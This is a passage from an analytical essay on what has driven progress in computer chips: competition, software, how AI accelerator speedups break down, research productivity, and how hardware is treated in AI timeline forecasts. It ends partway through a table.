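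Without AMD, Intel's chips would have improved 4.2 per cent faster, prices would have been 50 per cent higher, and consumers would have been $12 billion a year worse off. The reason is that processors don't wear out. In 2004, 82 per cent of PC purchases were replacements, so Intel was always competing with the chips it had already sold. It had to improve its chips to keep selling them, and without a rival it could charge more for each improvement.

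The effect on progress is small. Processor performance was doubling about every seven quarters, and a rate 4.2 per cent faster would have put Intel about two quarters ahead after 12 years. In the model, reaching that rate would have taken twice the industry's research spending, $1.67 billion a quarter instead of $830 million.

Whether competition speeds up innovation also depends on the market. In the model, it does if buyers care a lot about quality and little about price. A monopolist would also innovate less than two rivals if enough first-time buyers kept arriving, since it would depend less on upgrades. The same is true if firms ignore the effect of today's sales on tomorrow's demand. Progress is fastest, at 4.8 per cent above the actual rate, when AMD is excluded from half the market, a scenario that Goettler and Gordon ran because of claims that Intel had unfairly shut AMD out.

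A later episode suggests the opposite. AMD sold 64-bit processors for ordinary PCs before Intel did, and in the early 2000s many in the industry thought Intel's designs had fallen behind. Intel responded in mid-2006 with Core 2 Duo, which ran at a lower clock speed but did more work per cycle. In Flamm's index, Intel's prices fell by about 10 per cent a year in the two years before 2006 and by 35 per cent a year in the three years after. AMD dropped out of the expensive end of the market within months, and the fall in prices slowed again after 2009. The timing is consistent with the view that competition from AMD forced Intel to improve its design, but the power limit would have forced Intel to abandon its old design anyway.

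There is fairly strong evidence that competition affects prices, but only weak and mixed evidence that it affects the pace of improvement. This suggests a smaller role for competition than Mollick gives to Japanese competition in memory chips, where a late firm could lose the whole market for a product generation.

### Software as the replacement

Flamm concluded that software may replace cheaper hardware as the main source of improvement over the next 50 years. Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues made the fullest case for this in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (*Science*, 2020). They expected future gains to come from better software, better algorithms and hardware specialised for particular tasks.

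Their main example is a program that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. Written in Python, a popular but slow language, it took about seven hours on a server with 18 cores. Rewriting it in C made it 47 times as fast. Using all the cores, arranging the work to suit the caches and using instructions that handle several numbers at once cut the time to about 0.4 seconds, more than 60,000 times as fast as the original.

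On a log scale, the change of language accounted for about 35 per cent of that gain. The other 65 per cent came from using cores, caches and special instructions that chip designers had already built with the extra transistors. Much of the "software" gain therefore came from hardware improvements that earlier programs had not used, and it can be made only once. Leiserson and colleagues expected such gains to be uneven and to diminish, unlike the regular improvement from smaller transistors. Libquantum is an example of an uneven gain. Better compilers made it 18 times as fast because it happened to spend its time in one loop.

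Studies that Flamm collected found that the quality-adjusted price of mass-market software fell by 6 to 20 per cent a year, much more slowly than the price of processors in their best years. Specialised hardware avoids the need to rewrite every program, but its sales must cover its design costs, so it is profitable only for tasks that a great many buyers want to run.

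## AI chips: how much came from smaller transistors

Neural networks have enough users to justify specialised hardware, and most of their work is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Over the past decade chipmakers have rebuilt graphics processors (GPUs) around that operation. By Nvidia's count, peak speed on AI arithmetic rose about a thousandfold in ten years. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, attributes only a factor of 2.5 to finer manufacturing processes. For ordinary processors, manufacturing and design had contributed nearly equally.

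### What specialisation changed

A processor spends energy fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching the numbers before it does any arithmetic. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction on a GPU, with all energy figures adjusted to an old 45-nanometre process. A single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5 picojoules, so overhead uses nearly all the energy. To spread this overhead over more arithmetic, in 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply two small matrices and add a third in one instruction.

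| Instruction | Operations | Energy for arithmetic | Energy with overhead | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-and-add | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 31.5 pJ | 15.8 pJ |
| Four multiply-and-adds | 8 | 6 pJ | 36 pJ | 4.5 pJ |
| Multiply-and-add of 4×4 matrices | 128 | 110 pJ | 140 pJ | 1.1 pJ |

Narrower number formats reduced the energy and chip area needed for arithmetic. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so halving the number of bits in both cuts the work to about a quarter. According to Dally's figures, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules, while multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2. The 8-bit circuit is also about 27 times smaller.

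A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so Nvidia limits the loss of precision by giving each small group of numbers its own scale and by clipping extreme values. In a talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally said that Nvidia's 4-bit format is about as accurate as a 6-bit one without these techniques.

Chips since 2020 can also skip multiplications by zero. They do up to twice as much useful work when a matrix has a regular form of sparsity, with at least two zeros in every four neighbouring numbers.

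The remaining changes were to memory and packaging. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, a study by four MIT researchers, reports that Nvidia moved its datacentre chips in 2016 to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM described earlier. The move more than doubled the top transfer rate, from 333 to 732 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's dies had meanwhile grown to about the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so the Blackwell generation of 2024 joined two such dies in one package.

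Dies this large usually contain defects, so Nvidia builds in spare parts. The full design behind its 2022 H100 chip has 18,432 ordinary cores, but Nvidia sells versions with only 16,896 or 14,592 enabled, so it can still sell a die with a few faulty cores.

### Dividing the thousandfold gain

Dally's thousandfold gain compares Nvidia's K20X of 2012, at about 4 trillion operations a second, with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. In the 2026 talk he extended the comparison to Blackwell and reported a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years. He gave no multiple for complex instructions in that talk, so the figure of 13 below comes from dividing the total gain by the other factors.

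| Cause | Gain, 2012–22 | Log share | Gain, 2012–24 | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 13× | 30% |
| Finer process | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Second die | none | none | 2× | 8% |
| Total | 1,000× | 100% | 5,000× | 100% |

The energy figures above support Dally's estimate of a 12.5-fold gain from complex instructions. Moving from single operations to small matrices cuts the energy per operation about 14-fold.

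The entry for number formats is more doubtful. On a given Nvidia chip, halving the width of the numbers usually doubles the speed rather than quadrupling it, partly because the resources needed to move numbers around the chip fall only in proportion to their width. By that measure, going from 32 bits to 8 gives a factor of 4, which lowers its share of the thousandfold gain from 40 to 20 per cent. Dally's factor of 16 includes everything that smaller multipliers make possible, such as the extra ones that designers fit into the space saved.

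Dally may also give the manufacturing process too little credit. He measured its contribution by the threefold improvement in performance per watt between the 28-nanometre and 4-nanometre generations. The generation names suggest a sevenfold shrink, but he called these numbers "a little bit made up" and said the spacing of the metal wires had shrunk by slightly less than three times. Even so, a shrink of nearly three times in each direction makes room for about eight times as many components in the same area.

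The energy each component used fell only threefold, so a chip could use all its components only if it drew about 2.7 times as much power. The power ratings of Nvidia's fastest chips also rose about 2.7-fold in 12 years, or 8.6 per cent a year. Dally's list has no entry for extra power, so the gain from it must be included in the other entries. If smaller transistors and the power needed to use them are counted together, they account for a factor of 8, which is 24 per cent of the 5,000-fold gain on a log scale.

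Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores gives an upper limit. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a 2025 single-die graphics card from the Blackwell generation, does about 105 trillion such operations a second, 27 times as many as the K20X. That is nearly 40 per cent of the gain on a log scale, but it also includes the effects of a larger die, a faster clock and better design. So smaller transistors supplied somewhere between an eighth and a little over a third of the gain, and a figure near a quarter seems most reasonable.

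### Progress with the number format held fixed

Nvidia also promotes its progress as "Huang's law", after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. One version compares a 2016 chip doing 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second with Blackwell doing 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations, counting the benefit of sparsity. The implied growth rate is 138 per cent a year. According to the MIT study, mixing number formats inflates the rate to nearly double the study's own highest estimate of 73 per cent a year. Formats can't keep shrinking, so the mixed trend is also a poor basis for a forecast.

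Changing the format from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about 4 on this measure, and sparsity for another factor of 2. Together they make up 30 per cent of the thousandfold gain on a log scale. The remaining 130-fold gain over eight years is still large, but starting the period just before Nvidia introduced tensor cores inflates the rate.

The MIT researchers, who include Kenneth Flamm, fitted trends to 102 Nvidia datacentre chips released from 2007 to 2025, without counting sparsity.

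| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 62% | 1.43 years | 127× |
| 32-bit operations | 51% | 1.67 years | 63× |
| 64-bit operations (chips with many 64-bit units) | 40% | 2.05 years | 29× |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.3 years | 8× |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 years | 8× |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 years | 4× |
| Rated power | 5% | 15 years | 1.6× |

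Even these series mix formats a little. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds for earlier years. From 2020, the 32-bit series uses the speeds of tensor cores, whose "32-bit" format has the range of a 32-bit number but the precision of a 16-bit one. The 64-bit series is more consistent, but it understates what Nvidia could have done, because Nvidia has been cutting back on 64-bit circuits to make room for AI arithmetic. Its top 2025 chip does fewer 64-bit operations per second than the H100 did.

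Rahman, at Epoch AI, had found growth of only 36 per cent a year in 16-bit speed. The estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI treated tensor cores and ordinary cores as separate series, while the MIT researchers joined them on the grounds that both compete for the same space on the chip. Joining them seems right for measuring past progress, since users did get the jump in speed. But tensor cores can be introduced only once, so the slower rate may be the better guide to future growth.

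### Memory, power and price

Nvidia's chips can now do about 17 times as many 16-bit operations for each byte they can read from memory as they could a decade earlier. This ratio matters a great deal for inference (running a trained model).

Suppose a language model has 70 billion weights (the numbers it learned in training), each stored in one byte. To produce one word for one user, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes and do about 140 billion operations. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the H100 a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second, which is enough for about 48 words a second. Its 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second would be enough for about 14,000. Operators narrow this gap by serving many users with each read of the weights, but tensor cores still spend much of their time waiting for data.

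Peak operations per second can therefore mislead in either direction. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and the links between chips.

Software is another reason actual speed differs from peak speed. Dally's 2023 slides show that better software alone made the A100, Nvidia's 2020 chip, up to 2.5 times as fast in training tests within two and a half years. The H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 was at first, though its peak speed on Dally's chart is only 3.2 times the A100's.

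Buyers also paid more for each chip. Launch prices rose by 15 per cent a year across all the datacentre chips in the MIT study, and by 23 per cent a year for the fastest model of each year. As a result, speed per dollar at 16 bits grew by 41 per cent a year, compared with 62 per cent for speed alone. On a log scale, higher prices offset a little over a quarter of the gain in speed. The price figures are uncertain because Nvidia seldom publishes prices and the researchers had to leave out about a third of the chips. Power ratings of the fastest models also rose, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025.

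### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff argued in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019) that accelerators, which are chips specialised for one kind of work, rely on better transistors far more than people think. They collected data on 1,612 processors and 1,001 GPUs and used it to predict a chip's speed from its process, area, clock speed and power limit. They then divided a chip's actual improvement by its predicted improvement to get the "chip specialisation return", the part of the gain that comes from using the same transistors better.

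Bitcoin mining is a good test of how much transistors contribute because the calculation never changes. The performance per unit of area of chips designed only for mining rose 510-fold in under four years. Better transistors contributed 307-fold and design only 1.7-fold, so transistors supplied 92 per cent of the gain on a log scale. Specialisation had brought its large gain earlier, when miners replaced general processors with custom chips. On graphics tasks, GPU speed rose up to 16-fold, but the return on specialisation, meaning the gain that better transistors do not explain, ranged from 1.0-fold to 1.6-fold and showed no lasting improvement.

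Neural networks were an exception. Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied reprogrammable chips running two image-recognition networks and found specialisation returns of up to sixfold within a few years. They expected these gains to level off as the field matured, and repeated in Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip designers, that each optimisation can be made only once. Seven months after their paper appeared, Dally (2019) gave nearly the opposite forecast in *The Future of Computing*, telling a conference that manufacturing was no longer helping but that accelerators could continue to improve.

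From the A100 to Blackwell, peak speed on Nvidia's favoured measure rose 16-fold in four years. By Nvidia's counts, the number of transistors rose 3.8-fold, from 54 billion to 208 billion, and about half of that increase (on a log scale) came from adding a second die. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doubled the speed. That leaves a factor of about 2.1 for better design and higher power. On a log scale, the additional transistors accounted for 48 per cent of the gain, the narrower format for 25 per cent and everything else for 27 per cent.

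Fuchs and Wentzlaff were therefore right that progress would keep depending on the supply of transistors, but their numbers were too pessimistic. They assumed that 5 nanometres would be the last process, and chipmakers have since moved to finer ones. They also projected that neural-network performance on reprogrammable chips could improve only about another two to three and a half times. Nvidia's speed per die at 16 bits has risen about tenfold since 2017, though its chips are a different type. Fuchs and Wentzlaff had also warned that neural networks were hard to predict from only four years of data.

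Their argument looks stronger when applied to Dally's list. By his account, overhead is about 11 per cent on Nvidia's current GPUs, so removing all of it would make them only about 1.1 times as efficient. Complex instructions supplied almost a third of the 5,000-fold gain but can add almost nothing more. Number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 4 and can be halved only twice more, to a single bit. Moore reached a similar conclusion in 1975 about cleverness.

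Dally has other ideas, though none has yet produced a gain close to a factor of 13. One is to store the logarithms of numbers, which turns each multiplication into an addition. For 4-bit numbers, this also limits the worst rounding error to 9 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for a floating-point format. But additions become harder, because the chip must first convert the numbers back. He also hopes to skip more zeros and to stack memory closer to the arithmetic circuits.

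### Epoch AI's forecast of the limit

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) examined when smaller transistors would stop making GPUs faster. It modelled the speeds of 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 using process size and number of cores, which together explained 95 per cent of the variation on a log scale.

In this model, process size halved every 4.76 years, so the area of a transistor should have halved every 2.4 years. Epoch AI gives 3.2 years, which does not follow from its own trend. Core counts doubled only every 2.7 years, so smaller transistors alone could have made room for all the extra cores. A forecaster relying on this model would credit miniaturisation with nearly all progress, compared with about an eighth for one relying on Dally. The estimates differ mostly because Epoch AI counted only 32-bit operations on ordinary cores and left out tensor cores.

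In the forecast, transistors stop shrinking at between 0.7 and about 3 nanometres, most likely around 2030. Designers can then still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, until they can't simplify the cores any further, most likely around 2033. After that, performance stays flat at between 10^14 and 10^15 operations a second. The model's range for when this plateau begins is 2027 to 2035.

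So far the forecast has held up for the circuits it modeled. The RTX 5090's 1.05 × 10^14 operations a second is at the bottom of the final range. At the model's rate for top GPUs, a doubling every 2.7 years, performance would reach the top of the range in late 2033. But the model omitted tensor cores, which have mattered more for AI than the circuits it included. The H100's tensor cores already do 10^15 operations a second in Nvidia's reduced-precision 32-bit format, according to Dally's slides.

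The dates also depend on treating process names as real sizes. Epoch AI defended this by showing that the names had tracked the smallest dimension of a transistor. If the names now shrink much faster than the wiring, as Dally says, the model's date for reaching the limit will be too early. The model also leaves out stacked circuits, which could raise the limit, and includes heat only indirectly.

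### What buyers get for their money

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar for AI chips has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023, but the estimate is fairly uncertain, with a range from 36 to 66 per cent. Values in the next table are relative to the H100 at its 2025 price, which is set to 1.

| Chip | Performance per dollar, late 2025 | Share of spending, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 1% |
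| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 26% |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 3% |
| Others | 2.42 | 15% |

The table prices Amazon's and Google's chips at what each company pays its suppliers, without a margin like Nvidia's. The two custom chips in the table accounted for about 5 per cent of spending and 11 per cent of the performance.

A high profit margin lowers price-performance but doesn't slow its growth unless the margin keeps rising. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000. If rivals forced the price down to $20,000, buyers would get twice as much for their money without any better technology. At the normal growth rate of 49 per cent a year, that gain would take 1.7 years. A second halving would bring the price down to cost.

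Competition has not yet forced such a cut. In 2017 Nvidia's best datacentre chip was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's at 16 bits because it had tensor cores. AMD added similar circuits in 2020, and by 2025 its best chip was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's. The MIT researchers still don't expect a major shift in the market, mainly because so much AI software is written for Nvidia's programming tools. Earlier evidence on Intel and AMD suggested that competition affects prices more than the pace of improvement. In AI chips, competition has so far narrowed the speed gap more visibly than it has lowered prices.

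Regulation also affects average performance per dollar. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within US export limits for China, and by Epoch AI's measure it gave about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. In one quarter of early 2025, buyers spent $4.4 billion on the H20, about a tenth of the total. Without the H20, that quarter's average would have been about 9 per cent higher.

According to Epoch AI's quarterly data, the computing power sold each quarter grew about 40-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. Quarterly spending rose 16-fold in constant dollars and performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so spending accounted for 75 per cent of the growth on a log scale. In the last of those years, as buyers moved to Blackwell chips, performance per dollar rose 1.8-fold and spending 1.6-fold, so performance per dollar accounted for 57 per cent of the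 growth.

### Supply in 2026

Demand for AI chips now exceeds what factories can make, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and a single Taiwanese company manufactures almost all the leading ones. An accelerator needs processor dies, memory stacks and a package that joins them, so a shortage of any one limits output. Smaller transistors do nothing to relieve a shortage of memory or packaging.

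Memory has been the clearest case, because of the shortage that began in 2025. Epoch AI found that AI chips used more than 90 per cent of the high-bandwidth memory made that year. If chipmakers pass the higher price of memory on to buyers instead of accepting lower margins, performance per dollar will grow more slowly in 2026, even if each new chip improves as much as the last. Packaging has become harder too, since a Blackwell package joins two of the largest printable dies and eight stacks of memory.

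Shipments of custom chips are growing quickly. The total computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by 65 per cent to about 800,000, which accounts for 72 per cent of the growth in computing power on a log scale. More powerful chips account for the rest.

Google has also begun selling TPUs to outside customers, including the AI developer Anthropic. In *AI chip sales*, Epoch AI plans to value TPUs at the average price that all buyers pay once such sales begin. The chips' measured performance per dollar will then probably fall, even with no change in their technology, because outside customers will pay Google a margin.

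## Research effort as a driver, and its use in AI timeline models

Smaller transistors, narrower number formats and joined dies all took years of engineering work, which none of the decompositions so far includes. If each doubling takes more research than the last, the trend lasts only while research budgets keep growing, so a forecaster has to predict those budgets as well as transistor improvements.

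### Eighteen times the research for the same doubling

Four economists measured the growth in research on chips. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from an identity that growth economists use:

rate of improvement = research productivity × research effort

They based the rate of improvement on the number of transistors on a processor, which has doubled about every two years since 1971. That is 35 per cent a year with continuous compounding, or 41 per cent from one year to the next. They assumed that the rate had stayed constant rather than measuring it year by year.

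To measure research effort, they added up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 chip equipment makers around the world. They divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. For example, $100 million of research spending equals 5,000 "effective researchers" if a skilled worker earns $20,000, but 1,000 if a skilled worker earns $100,000. The OECD points out that this isn't a headcount, because some of the money pays for equipment and materials.

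Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the assumed rate of improvement stayed the same. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8 per cent a year, halving about every ten years. The published version, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, *American Economic Review*, 2020), keeps the 18-fold figure.

The measured rise in research effort depends on whose research is counted. Samsung and IBM make many things besides chips, so Bloom and colleagues estimated each conglomerate's chip research from the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. A narrower count makes the same adjustment for chip firms. About 75 per cent of Intel's patents were for semiconductors in its early years, but only 8 per cent by 2010.

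| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Fall in research productivity per year | Doublings of transistor count per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18× | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad count, conglomerates and newer memory makers at half weight | 26× | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Narrow count, using patent shares for all firms | 8× | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow count, conglomerates and newer memory makers at half weight | 11× | 5.6% | 6.3 |

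The last column divides 35 per cent by the growth rate of effort. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise in effort, but Intel was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4 per cent of the industry's research, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one firm.

### What happens when effort stops growing

To explain why productivity fell, Bloom and colleagues used a model in which improvement gets harder as the technology advances:

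rate of improvement = α × A^(−β) × S

Here A is the level of the technology (the transistor count), S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder. For chips, β is about 0.2, which is the 7 per cent annual fall in research productivity divided by the 35 per cent annual growth in transistor count. Each doubling of the count therefore cuts research productivity by 13 per cent.

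That penalty is small compared with the one for the American economy as a whole, where Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4, so each doubling of productivity makes the next about ten times as hard. Chips have the lowest positive β of all the cases they study. Research productivity in chips nevertheless fell faster than in the whole economy, because the small penalty accumulated over about 21 doublings. They think demand explains why firms kept paying, since so many products use chips that better ones were worth the rising cost.

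In this model, steady exponential improvement needs steady exponential growth in research effort, and the rate of improvement equals the growth rate of effort divided by β. If effort has been growing at 7 per cent a year and then stays constant, the transistor count t years later is (1 + 0.07t)^5 times its value when growth in effort stopped.

| Years after effort stops growing | Improvement per year | Doubling time | Transistor count, start = 1 | Same, if effort had kept growing |
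|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 2.0 years | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 21% | 3.4 years | 14 | 33 |
| 20 | 15% | 4.8 years | 80 | 1,100 |
| 30 | 11% | 6.1 years | 290 | 36,000 |

If research effort levels off, progress slows gradually, and observers could easily miss the change for the first few years. Halving effort has a more visible effect because it immediately halves the rate of improvement. Bostrom's 1998 remark that progress could slow if research funding levelled off fits this model well.

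In the formula, the transistor count grows as the fifth power of all the research ever done, so each doubling of that total brings five doublings of the count. This resembles an experience curve with research in place of production.

The model also assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses a more general version that raises S to a power λ, which is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. It cites a review of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind. Bloom and colleagues tried a λ of 0.75. At that value, research productivity in chips falls by 5.1 per cent a year instead of 6.8, and doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 68 per cent.

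### Doubts about the eighteenfold figure

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, objected that the result depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that each raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the industry was producing ideas over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971 with 18 times the research effort, so research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argued that economists shouldn't treat exponential growth as the default just because it is easy to write down. It was responding to an earlier draft, which put the rise in effort at more than 25-fold.

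Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that their finding concerns the effort needed to sustain exponential growth. That effort is what matters for forecasting. Using the alternative unit doesn't make the forecast more optimistic unless research productivity keeps rising. If a fixed team added the same number of transistors every year, starting from a growth rate of 35 per cent, the count would rise only 4.5-fold in ten years, compared with 14-fold in the table above.

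Guzey and colleagues also showed how an 18-fold rise in effort could disappear:

- The narrow patent count reduces it to 8-fold.
- If half of today's semiconductor patents concern things like solar cells and sensors, it is 4-fold.
- If the best engineers have left for software, so that the typical researcher has a quarter as many ideas, effort hasn't risen at all.
- If older and more bureaucratic firms make research twice as difficult, effort has halved.

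The reduction to 8-fold rests on data, but the other steps are assumptions, and Guzey and colleagues themselves think it very unlikely that effort stayed constant. Their point about talent is good, though. Bloom and colleagues argue that wages already adjust for talent, since weaker researchers earn less and so count for less, but pay varies much less than ability. For example, Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple, earned $25,000 as an engineer in 1976, about 22 per cent more than the average man with a degree.

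Forecasts are not very sensitive to the exact estimate of how much research effort has risen. When the model is refitted to each estimate, ten years of constant effort raise the transistor count 14-fold if effort had previously risen 26-fold, 17-fold if it had risen 8-fold, and 21-fold if it had risen 4-fold. All three are well below the 33-fold increase on the old trend.

A more serious problem is that research effort rose over time, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of time itself. Because Bloom and colleagues assumed constant growth in transistor counts, their 18-fold fall in productivity is just the inverse of the 18-fold rise in effort, and it can't show that the extra research caused the progress. A rule that the count grows 35 per cent a year regardless of research effort fits the same history equally well, and it predicts a 33-fold rise in ten years of constant effort.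 Wright's law and Moore's law were hard to separate for the same reason. Erdil and colleagues found that in other fields, too, models that include a measure of research often fit the data no better than models that leave it out.

The effort measure may also partly reflect market size. Firms with larger sales can afford more research, and some of it goes into designing more kinds of chip or, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledge, into defending a market position. The patent adjustment removes research outside semiconductors but doesn't separate research on transistor density from research on, for example, new car chips. If sales drove the spending, and part of that spending did nothing for density, research productivity fell by less than 18-fold. It is still fairly safe to conclude that it fell. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone really believed that the same number of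 equally good researchers had worked on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005, and even their critics didn't believe that.

Transistor count may be the wrong measure of research output. It includes the gain from larger dies, and users care more about speed and price. By Flamm's figures, growth in processor performance slowed by more than two-thirds between the late 1990s and the years after 2005, so research productivity measured by performance fell about three times further than transistor count implies. For AI chips, transistor count overstates the fall, because their speed has grown faster than the count.

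A broader objection is that firms still have plenty of ideas but struggle to sell them. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* (2025) reports that Teresa Fort and colleagues found the average American firm's patents per dollar of research had, if anything, risen since 1977. Difficulty selling ideas may help explain slow growth in the wider economy, but it can't account for Bloom and colleagues' result for chips, because they counted transistors on processors that had already reached the market.

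### Returns on investment in a debate about AI

AI forecasters became interested in these returns because AI systems might one day do the research. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, written at MIRI, asked how much further improvement an AI would get by reinvesting its improvements in itself. He compared this to a nuclear pile, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. The Chicago pile of 1942 averaged 1.0006 new neutrons per neutron and doubled its output every two minutes.

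Yudkowsky laid out three positions on returns. If returns are poor, faster chips accomplish little more than slower ones, so Intel has no reason to build new factories and Moore's law ends for lack of demand as well as for technical reasons. If returns are just above one, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, a view he attributed roughly to Hanson. If returns are high, an AI can quickly improve its software or acquire more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

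Yudkowsky gave the chip industry no numerical weight in these scenarios. He proposed that each side write down its return curve, so that evidence such as Moore's law could prove some of them wrong. Bloom's model is one such curve. If AI systems do all the research on chips, and the amount they do rises in proportion to the transistor count A, the rate of improvement is proportional to A^(1−β). Each improvement then speeds up the next if β is below 1, and for chips β is only 0.2. This result is surprising for a paper often cited as bad news about progress.

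If progress began at the historical rate, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next about 10, then 6, then 3.5. With the β of 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the economy as a whole, each doubling would instead take longer than the last. The acceleration depends on two false assumptions, that new chips reach AI researchers as soon as they are designed and that research needs nothing except computing. Still, the calculation shows why forecasters who take Bloom's numbers at face value can reach dramatic conclusions about AI.

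### Hardware in the timeline models

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated when developers could afford enough computing to train a transformative AI. Its best guess assumed that the cost of computing would halve about every two and a half years and eventually level off because of limits on how far the technology can go. At that halving rate, which is slower than Epoch AI's recent trend for AI chips, a dollar buys about 16 times as much computing after ten years. Neither the halving rate nor the levelling off explicitly depends on research budgets.

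Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the same organisation, on how quickly AI might advance once it starts to automate work, treated research as an explicit cause of hardware improvement. In the report, each doubling of cumulative hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. Bloom's baseline figure is close, at 5.1, but it is for transistors per chip, so the two need not agree. If research kept growing at 6.8 per cent a year, the slow price trend that Grace found in 2017 would imply about 2.8 doublings per doubling of research, and Epoch AI's recent trend about 5.9.

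The two approaches give similar results while research effort is constant. Cotra's trend gives a 16-fold gain in ten years, and Bloom's model gives 14-fold, though in transistor count. But if AI systems suddenly and permanently raised research effort tenfold, the simple form of the model would give a gain of about 33,000-fold after ten years, while Cotra's trend would still give 16-fold. The research parameter therefore matters most in the situation these reports focus on, which is also the furthest from the 1971–2014 data.

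The compute forecast published with the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 went back to extrapolating trends. It projected that the world's stock of AI computing would grow about 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 a year and greater production a factor of 1.65. On a log scale, better chips account for 37 per cent of the growth and greater production for 63 per cent. In Epoch AI's sales data for 2023 to 2025, higher spending also accounted for most of the growth, though that spending includes higher prices per chip.

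Neither factor in *AI 2027*'s split depends on research effort. That is a reasonable simplification over less than three years, because most of the chips that will be on sale in that time are already in development.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress: by improving software, chip technology (the design and manufacturing methods that make each chip better) or chip production (the number of chips factories make). Forethought expects AI to automate software work first, because developers can train new models quickly, and chip production last, because it requires new factories.

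In its fastest scenario, software alone is enough for progress to accelerate. If it isn't, better chip technology might add enough, and if that also falls short, AI would need to expand chip production too. Cotra's and Davidson's measure, computing per dollar, combines chip technology and production, since a chip may be cheaper because of a better design or a larger factory.

### AI in chip design

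AI already does some chip design work. Google DeepMind's white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an AI system that writes and tests programs. Google applied it to the matrix multiplication circuit in its TPU chips, and it found a way to remove unnecessary bits. Google's engineers checked the change and included it in an upcoming chip. Design software used at a later stage independently found the same unnecessary bits, so the chip would probably have been about as good without the AI.

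The same system had a more measurable effect on software. It made one important routine in training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by about 1 per cent. This agrees with Forethought's order, which puts software first, but the evidence comes from a single system at a single company.

Faster design shortens only part of the work on a new chip. Suppose a chip takes a year to design and another year to manufacture, test and put into volume production. If AI made design ten times as fast, the whole project would take about 13 months instead of 24. Even instant design would only halve the time. Better design tools would not have removed the obstacle Intel faced after 2014, which was a manufacturing process that arrived two years late.

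Experiments impose a similar limit on research into new processes. Engineers have to run trial wafers through machines, and part of the research spending that Bloom and colleagues counted pays for equipment and materials. AI could increase the number of researchers much faster than anyone could add machines. The effect of adding researchers depends on how easily thinking can replace testing. The following invented cases show this, each assuming ten times as many researchers, the same laboratories, and a β of 0.2.

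| How research depends on laboratories | Research effort | Transistor count after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers need no laboratories | 10× | 33,000× |
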